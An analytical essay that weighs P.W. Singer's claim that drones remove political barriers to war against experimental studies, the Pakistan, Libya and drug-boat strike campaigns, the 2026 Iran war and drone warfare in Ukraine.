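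Another of their findings fits Singer's argument better. Drones increased support least for fighting terrorists, a cause for which Americans would accept losses anyway. They increased it more for causes Americans cared about less, though the evidence for this was weaker. Singer feared that a public with nothing at stake would approve such wars with little scrutiny.

### What people hear about civilians

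Support for drone strikes also depends on what people know about the victims. According to Walsh and Schulzke's summary of work by the political scientist Sarah Kreps, support dropped when a poll question mentioned a high likelihood of harming civilians or suggested that the strikes might be illegal under international law. Kreps concluded that most polls play down these consequences and so overstate public support. The wording of a question could easily affect support more than the type of weapon does, as it did in the YouGov experiment, where a high risk to civilians reduced support for an attack about twice as much as the use of ground troops did.

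Walsh and Schulzke also found that a reputation for precision can backfire. They led some people to expect few civilian deaths from a strike and others to expect more, then described the same outcome to everyone. Those who had expected few deaths felt more regret and more sympathy for the victims' families, and were less satisfied with the strike. The effect was weaker when the strike came from a piloted aircraft. Precision helps build public support for drone strikes, but it may also make the public less forgiving when the strikes kill civilians. Singer expected the public to watch more of war and experience less of it, but the participants in this study still felt a good deal when told about the deaths.

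### When someone shoots down a drone

Singer's main fear was about the people who order attacks, rather than the public. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, has studied how military officers react in a crisis between states. His *Wargame of Drones* (2022) starts with two incidents in or near Turkish airspace in late 2015. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The crew may explain the difference, but the jet was also the second Russian aircraft Turkey had shot down in two months.

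To isolate the effect of the crew, Lin-Greenberg ran wargames, exercises in which players work through an imaginary crisis. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had half an hour to plan a response after a fictional state, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and a plane with a crew of four, all of whom died, for the other three.

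All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred protests, threats of sanctions and shows of force, and they joked about the loss. One agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Two of the teams that had lost a crew were ready to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, although they knew that this could widen the conflict. Seven teams is a very small sample, but if the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend a strike anyway, there was only about a 1 in 35 chance that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew.

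Because the crew died, the games can't separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of having people on board. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American officers about a similar incident and varied the pilot's fate. Even when the pilot survived, the officers wanted a stronger response than they did for a drone. This is consistent with a real case from 2019, when Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Donald Trump said it would have made a big difference if anyone had been on board.

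Lin-Greenberg's later book, *The Remote Revolution*, combines this restraint with Singer's worry. In a talk that Boston University covered under the same title, he argued that leaders start confrontations more readily when they don't risk their own people's lives, but that these confrontations tend to be less intense. Space Daily quotes him as writing that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that states can now clash over a drone without necessarily setting off wider fighting.

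The shoot-down games support only the claim about restraint, because they begin after someone has sent the aircraft. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) reports that when the officers playing Lin-Greenberg's games could send either a B-2 bomber or a similar uncrewed aircraft, some chose the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game". Many teams asked for both. Having less at stake with a drone can therefore be a disadvantage when a government wants to show that it is serious.

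Restraint may also invite attacks, because a rival that expects no retaliation has less reason to leave a drone alone. Lin-Greenberg found evidence of this in a further wargame. There could be more incidents, even if each is less dangerous. His findings concern crises between states, so they don't help much in understanding strikes on militants who can't shoot down a Predator.

### Whether a president would be swayed

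*Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2017) is a non-experimental study of George W. Bush and Barack Obama during the war in Afghanistan. It estimates each president's appetite for risk from his use of verbs. In *How Will Trump Wage War?*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, Macdonald and Schneider write that Obama's aversion to risk led him to rely heavily on drones, while Bush was more willing to use piloted aircraft. But two presidents are too few to separate temperament from circumstances, and the drone fleet had grown a great deal by the time Obama took office. Their explanation is also about which weapon a president picks, so it doesn't show that drones lead cautious presidents to order strikes they would otherwise have avoided.

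Presidents may benefit politically from drone strikes. Boddery and Klein (2021), in *Presidential use of diversionary drone force and public support*, surveyed 1,198 Americans to test whether a strike could distract them from trouble at home, and found that a successful one raised the president's approval. But a strike may fail, and a successful raid by piloted aircraft might bring the same benefit.

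The small shifts in the experiments probably would not change many decisions. Walsh and Schulzke point out that such shifts matter only when the public is closely divided. More than 70 per cent of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003, so Bush did not need drones to win them over. Presidents can also act without majority support, and people who oppose an attack in a survey may not care enough for it to affect their vote.

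Nearly everyone in these experiments was American, which leaves open how a Chinese or Russian officer would respond to losing a drone, a question raised in Military Times. Lin-Greenberg's players were not the elected officials who would make the final decision, and they knew nobody would die whatever they chose. People might also react differently to weapons that select their own targets. Walsh and Schulzke expected the public to like these weapons less than drones with human pilots, but didn't test this.

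The survey experiments also measure support for starting an attack, not for continuing a war. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as casualties mounted. Support for a war fought only with drones might never fall in that way, even if it began no higher. The former general who spoke to Singer worried about this possibility. An experiment in which people read one news story and give their opinion once cannot test it.

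## What governments did when they could strike without risk

In *Do Drones Undermine Democracy?*, an opinion article for The New York Times, Singer (2012) drew on recent American strikes to argue that drones remove "the last political barriers to war" because politicians no longer have to send condolence letters. By then the United States had more than 7,000 drones, and in 2011 its unmanned systems had carried out hundreds of strikes in six countries.

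### Pakistan and Libya

The United States had carried out more than 300 drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004. The CIA ran the campaign, and Congress never debated or voted on it. Singer contrasted this with the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, also in Pakistan. One of President Barack Obama's advisers called the decision to send Navy SEALs there for 40 minutes the "gutsiest call" of any recent president, yet few people talked about the decision to launch the drone strikes.

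Singer described Libya in more detail. In March 2011 the United States joined a NATO operation to stop Muammar Gaddafi's government from massacring civilians. The operation soon became an air war in support of the rebels. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, requires a president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to end the operation after 60 days unless Congress authorises it. Obama continued the operation past 60 days without authorisation. The White House argued that the law did not apply because there were no "U.S. ground troops, U.S. casualties or a serious threat thereof". It also argued that the mission and the risk of escalation were limited, according to FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group.

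American drones carried out at least 146 strikes in Libya and found targets for most of NATO's piloted strike jets. On June 21 Gaddafi's forces shot down a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. There was no crew to be killed or captured, and the story didn't make the next day's newspapers. In the week of the 145th drone strike, Obama notified Congress that he had sent 100 special operations troops to help Ugandan forces, under orders not to fight. Congress applauded him for the notification but did nothing about the much larger operation in Libya. Singer concluded that presidents now needed approval only for operations that "send people into harm's way".

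Singer supported most of the strikes in Pakistan, but he objected to how the government made the decision to carry them out. Evidence that the strikes worked would not answer that objection.

Singer also claimed that making the Libyan operation uncrewed was critical to "initiating it" without Congress. But by his own dates, the bombing began in March and the drones arrived on April 23, so the United States went to war in Libya without them. At most, drones helped Obama continue the operation after the deadline. Even that is uncertain, because European pilots were doing much of the bombing and the law covers only American forces. The White House might have made the same argument if Americans had only refueled the Europeans' jets.

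### Drones, air power or Congress

Two days after the article appeared, the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked for better evidence in *Bad Predator?* (2012), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva. She found five claims in Singer's argument that she considered plausible but not well supported. Three were that weapons fired from a safe distance make armed conflict more likely, that fear for their own citizens restrains leaders from starting wars, and that democratic debate prevents conflicts. The other two were that these weapons blur civilian and military roles and that they encourage leaders to avoid debate.

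Carpenter wanted evidence that remote weapons were increasing military disputes between states, or that countries with these weapons got into more disputes, other things being equal. She suggested comparing democracies with and without conscription to test whether danger to citizens restrains leaders, but she doubted that it did, since war had declined along with conscription. She accepted that leaders were avoiding debate about drone strikes, but asked whether the technology caused this or only made an old trend more obvious.

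Singer could reply that her statistics would leave out most of what worried him. A count of disputes between states might show little change while the CIA carried out 300 strikes on militants. He also had direct evidence that low risk helps leaders avoid debate, because the White House had cited the lack of danger to Americans as a reason it didn't need Congress's approval. This doesn't show that drones were necessary, however, and he had no comparable evidence that countries with drones fight more often.

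Carpenter also quoted the journalist Joshua Foust, who blamed Congress for giving presidents so much authority to kill, whatever weapon they used. This is a good objection in the case of Pakistan. Before the campaign there began, Congress had voted once, in 2001, to authorise force in very broad terms against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. The Obama administration relied on that law for its strikes on al-Qaeda.

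The other critic, a military blogger called Starbuck, compared drone strikes to the "Tomahawk diplomacy" of the 1990s, when the United States fired cruise missiles at its enemies, as it did in Sudan and Afghanistan in 1998. Kosovo is an even closer precedent for Libya. NATO's bombing in 1999 lasted 78 days, and Bill Clinton also passed the 60-day limit without specific authorisation. His lawyers argued that Congress had approved the war by paying for it. Obama's argument that there were no hostilities in Libya went further, because it meant he didn't need even that kind of approval.

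Presidents have continued to order attacks with weapons other than drones. In 2018 the United States struck Syria with missiles launched from ships and piloted aircraft after a chemical attack. In a May 2018 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel defended the strikes as one of many "limited engagements" that presidents had ordered without asking Congress. It had advised that the expected fighting would not amount to a war in the constitutional sense, an argument that a president could also make without drones.

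In December 2012, after Singer had restated his case in another article, the think tank CNAS published a longer reply, *The Silence and the Drones*, which has no byline on its website. It argued that the deep bond Singer described between Americans and their wars had never existed. The United States fought several wars before it first formally declared one, in 1812. Congress authorised some of them by statute, and often it simply kept funding them. The Navy and the Marines fought small wars abroad without a draft, and the writer thought this had weakened the political barriers to war far more than drones had. Covert action had weakened them too. Before Pearl Harbor, Franklin Roosevelt approved a secret air force, the Flying Tigers, to fight Japan in China, and the CIA later ran others for Cubans and Congolese.

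The writer also denied that casualties bring scrutiny. At least 17 Americans had died in a counterterrorism operation in the Philippines, and press reports of their deaths caused no backlash. Afghanistan hardly came up in the 2012 election, though far more had died there. The risk to soldiers hadn't prevented the invasion of Iraq either.

In Yemen and Somalia, the United States had also used cruise missiles, naval guns and crewed aircraft, and neither country could do much to shoot those aircraft down. The writer thought the United States used drones in Pakistan because the Pakistani government seemed to accept them, and noted that the strikes often slowed or stopped when relations got bad enough. Singer treated the bin Laden raid as a model of accountability, but officials had planned it entirely in secret.

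Singer has a good answer on Pakistan. If its government would accept drones but not piloted jets, then without drones the United States would have had to strike less or risk a serious quarrel. Drones would then have made force easier to use by making it acceptable to Pakistan, whatever American voters thought. The CNAS writer also conceded that robots allow changes in "quantity", and an increase from a few strikes to 300 is much of what Singer objected to. He has less of an answer on the Philippines and Afghanistan, because his argument depends on American deaths attracting attention, and they attracted little there.

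The number of strikes also depended on politics. Bergen, a journalist who studied the drone campaign, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that strikes in Pakistan fell by 40 per cent in 2011. He attributed this to some combination of pressure from the State Department, more oversight by Congress, concern for Pakistani feelings and the closure of a CIA drone base in Pakistan, and possibly also to a shortage of targets. Yemen had no reported drone strikes between the first one in 2002 and Obama's arrival in office in 2009, although the United States had armed drones throughout.

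The public silence did not last either. *Media Coverage of the Drone Program* (McKelvey, 2013) found that the press covered the Pakistan campaign poorly in 2009 and 2010. Coverage changed after the government began targeting American citizens and extended the strikes to more countries.

A passive Congress and secrecy explain much of what happened in Pakistan, and low-risk air power explains most of what happened in Libya. Drones made the most difference in Pakistan, where they made a campaign of hundreds of strikes practical.

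### The drug boats

In early September 2025 the United States began attacking boats that it said were smuggling drugs from Latin America. The first strike killed 11 people, and Ravert (2026), in *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers*, describes it as a drone strike. President Donald Trump's administration notified Congress, which started the 60-day period that the War Powers Resolution allows for military action without congressional approval. KVIA, a Texas television station, reported that shortly before the November deadline, T. Elliot Gaiser, head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told a small group of lawmakers that the administration didn't need an extension because the law didn't apply.

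A senior official told reporters that the War Powers Resolution covered, at its broadest, "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated*. The official argued that the strikes did not amount to "hostilities" because the military was carrying them out "largely by unmanned aerial vehicles", too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American.

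This is almost exactly the rule that Singer had said presidents were setting in 2012. It also goes further than the White House's argument over Libya, which cited both the lack of danger to Americans and the limits of the mission, in a conflict where Gaddafi's forces could shoot back. The official in 2025 relied on distance and named the drones.

The argument has legal problems. Brian Finucane of the International Crisis Group, quoted in Truthout's *Top DOJ Lawyer Claims Trump Doesn't Need Congressional Approval for Boat Strikes*, pointed out that Congress deliberately chose "hostilities" as a broader term than "armed conflict". Reason's *Trump Administration Insists Blowing Up Boats Is Not 'Hostilities'* added that Trump's own letter to Congress about the first strike cited the War Powers Resolution, whose relevant provision requires a report on hostilities.

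The boat strikes are Singer's strongest example, but even here drones may not have been essential. The force in the region included at least one crewed AC-130J gunship, which could probably have fired on a motorboat at little more risk to Americans than a drone. The official's argument depends on the victims being unable to hit back, so it would work nearly as well for a piloted aircraft out of their range, though drones made it easier to state.

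The Senate failed to advance a resolution that would have ended the strikes, according to *Guilt by Association*, from the Washington watchdog group POGO. By September 20, 2026, American forces had killed at least 231 people in 69 strikes, according to CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean*. A strike on November 30 killed six more, Ceder (2026) reported in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*. At least one American service member died on deployment in the Caribbean, when two US ships collided in February 2026, according to Homestead and Kavanagh's study of the operation for Brown University's Costs of War project.

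Singer wrote about the operation in December 2025 but did not repeat his 2012 argument. In *Sinking speedboats with a supercarrier*, published by Defense One, he complained that debates over the legality of the strikes had "obscured calculations of their cost". He counted a fleet that cost more than $40 billion to buy, at least 83 land-based aircraft and about 15,000 service members, all used to hunt motorboats worth less than $400,000. The boats' crews reportedly earned $500 a trip, and each Reaper drone cost $33 million, about 66,000 times that pay. Singer's selection of his own articles from 2025 and 2026 includes no title about war powers.

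Singer had worried that governments would go to war too readily when few American lives were at risk. Now he complained about the money, since a war can be expensive even when few Americans die. Kant expected citizens to hesitate because they would have to pay for a war as well as fight in it, but Americans would hardly have noticed this bill. *Ongoing Military Operations Around Venezuela Cost $31 Million per Day*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, found that the existing defence budget already covered all but about $2.8 million of the daily cost. That also weakens Singer's comparison because, as he acknowledged, the United States would have owned the ships anyway.

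Singer predicted that the expense would soon force Trump to "escalate or go home". He compared Trump's position to George W. Bush's in 2003, when the cost of keeping troops on Iraq's borders had helped push Bush towards invading. On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Singer was right about the escalation, but that doesn't show that cost caused it.

The raid also shows that drones don't fully explain Trump's use of force, because he chose to put Americans in danger after months of strikes that had posed almost no risk to them. Remote strikes might even lead to such decisions. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article on uncrewed war, cites General Matthew Ridgway's warning in the 1950s that the "cheap and easy way" of fighting from the air and sea could create a situation only large numbers of foot soldiers could control. The Venezuela raid fits this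 warning only loosely, since it was brief.

### A war with American casualties

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Ma (2026) describes a massive air campaign in *The U.S. has the world's most advanced military*. Crewed aircraft were an important part of the war, though how much of the bombing they did is unclear. Six Americans died in March when a refuelling tanker crashed in Iraq, and in December Iran was still complaining about American fighter jets over the Strait of Hormuz.

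Frank (2026) reports in *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23* that by the end of October the Pentagon had counted 23 American dead, 11 of them killed by enemy fire, and 865 wounded. More than half of the wounded were hurt in attacks after an April ceasefire. Reuters reported in *Trump to witness return of US soldiers killed in Iran war* (2026) that by July the war had also killed thousands of Iranians and cost American taxpayers at least $37.5 billion.

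Congress voted repeatedly on whether to halt the Iran war. Four days into the war, the Senate rejected a resolution to halt it by 53 votes to 47 (AP, *Senate Republicans vote down legislation to halt Iran war*, 2026). In April, a similar measure failed in the House by a single vote (AP, *House rejects effort to withdraw U.S. forces from Iran war*, 2026). The House passed one in early June, and the Senate approved it by 50 to 48 on June 23. According to Zengerle's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (2026), this was the first time both chambers had passed a resolution directing a president to withdraw forces from hostilities under the 1973 War Powers Resolution.

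The resolution to end the war had little effect. The White House said the law was unconstitutional and that hostilities had ended with the ceasefire. Under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, such a resolution has legal force only if it goes to the president for signature or veto, and this one did not. After Trump criticised the vote, the Senate reversed itself on a separate resolution the next day, according to NPR's *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war* (2026).

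A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June found that only one in four Americans thought the US-Israel war on Iran had been worth its costs. By October about 70 per cent said it had not been worth fighting, up five points from July, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Most Americans say US-Israel war on Iran not worth fighting* (2026).

Some of this fits Singer's account, since Congress fought much harder over the Iran war, which was killing Americans, than it had over Pakistan. But the Iran war was also larger and more expensive, and petrol prices were rising, so casualties don't fully explain the difference. On July 22 Trump attended the return of four American dead. *US House and Senate split on ending Trump's war in Iran* (2026) reported that the next day the House voted 214 to 208 to limit his war powers, while the Senate refused by 49 to 47. Two senators who had earlier supported the measure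 did not vote. In September another attempt failed in the Senate by one vote, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*.

Iran is a difficult case for the idea that the need to risk soldiers was the last barrier to war. Trump attacked a country that could hit back, without authorisation from Congress, and continued after Americans had died and most of the public had turned against him. Singer could answer that an air campaign still looked far less risky than an invasion, and that leaders often expect an easy victory. That is plausible, but it makes drones only a small part of the explanation. Iran also complicates Foust's criticism of Congress, because this time both chambers acted and still couldn't stop the president.

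### When both sides have drones

By 2026 Singer was drawing different lessons from Ukraine. In an interview with the magazine New Eastern Europe, he compared the war there to the Spanish Civil War of the 1930s, when armies combined tanks, aircraft and radio in new ways. He thought armies in Ukraine were doing the same with drones, robotics, artificial intelligence and networks. He said these technologies were causing "roughly 80 per cent" of casualties, and perhaps more.

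The interview began with a discussion of an attack near Lyptsi, in north-eastern Ukraine, which may have been the first fully robotic assault in modern warfare. The attackers took an enemy trench without sending anyone across the line. Machines can evidently spare soldiers' lives in a particular attack and still do most of the killing in the war as a whole. Singer's figure shows that replacing soldiers with machines doesn't necessarily keep deaths low when the enemy does the same. Those in danger include the Ukrainian operators, whom Russia hunts. The figure doesn't show that drones have made the war bloodier, since shells and bullets might have killed as many people without them.

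Drone crews in Nevada were safe because the people they attacked, such as militants in Pakistan or men in a motorboat, could not reach them. A government that expects its enemy to retaliate with thousands of drones has much less reason to think that using force will be easy.

Singer's recent writing is largely about this problem. In *The awful arithmetic of our wars* (Defense One, 2025), he estimated that Ukraine would build, buy and use more than four million drones that year, while the US Army aimed to acquire 50,000 the following year. In September 2025, 19 Russian drones of a type that can cost as little as $10,000 entered Polish airspace. NATO sent up a force worth half a billion dollars and shot down four of them with missiles that cost $1.6 million each.

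Singer's 2012 article warned that close to 50 other countries, including Iran, already had the technology. In 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* calls it the deadliest strike on US soldiers during the war.
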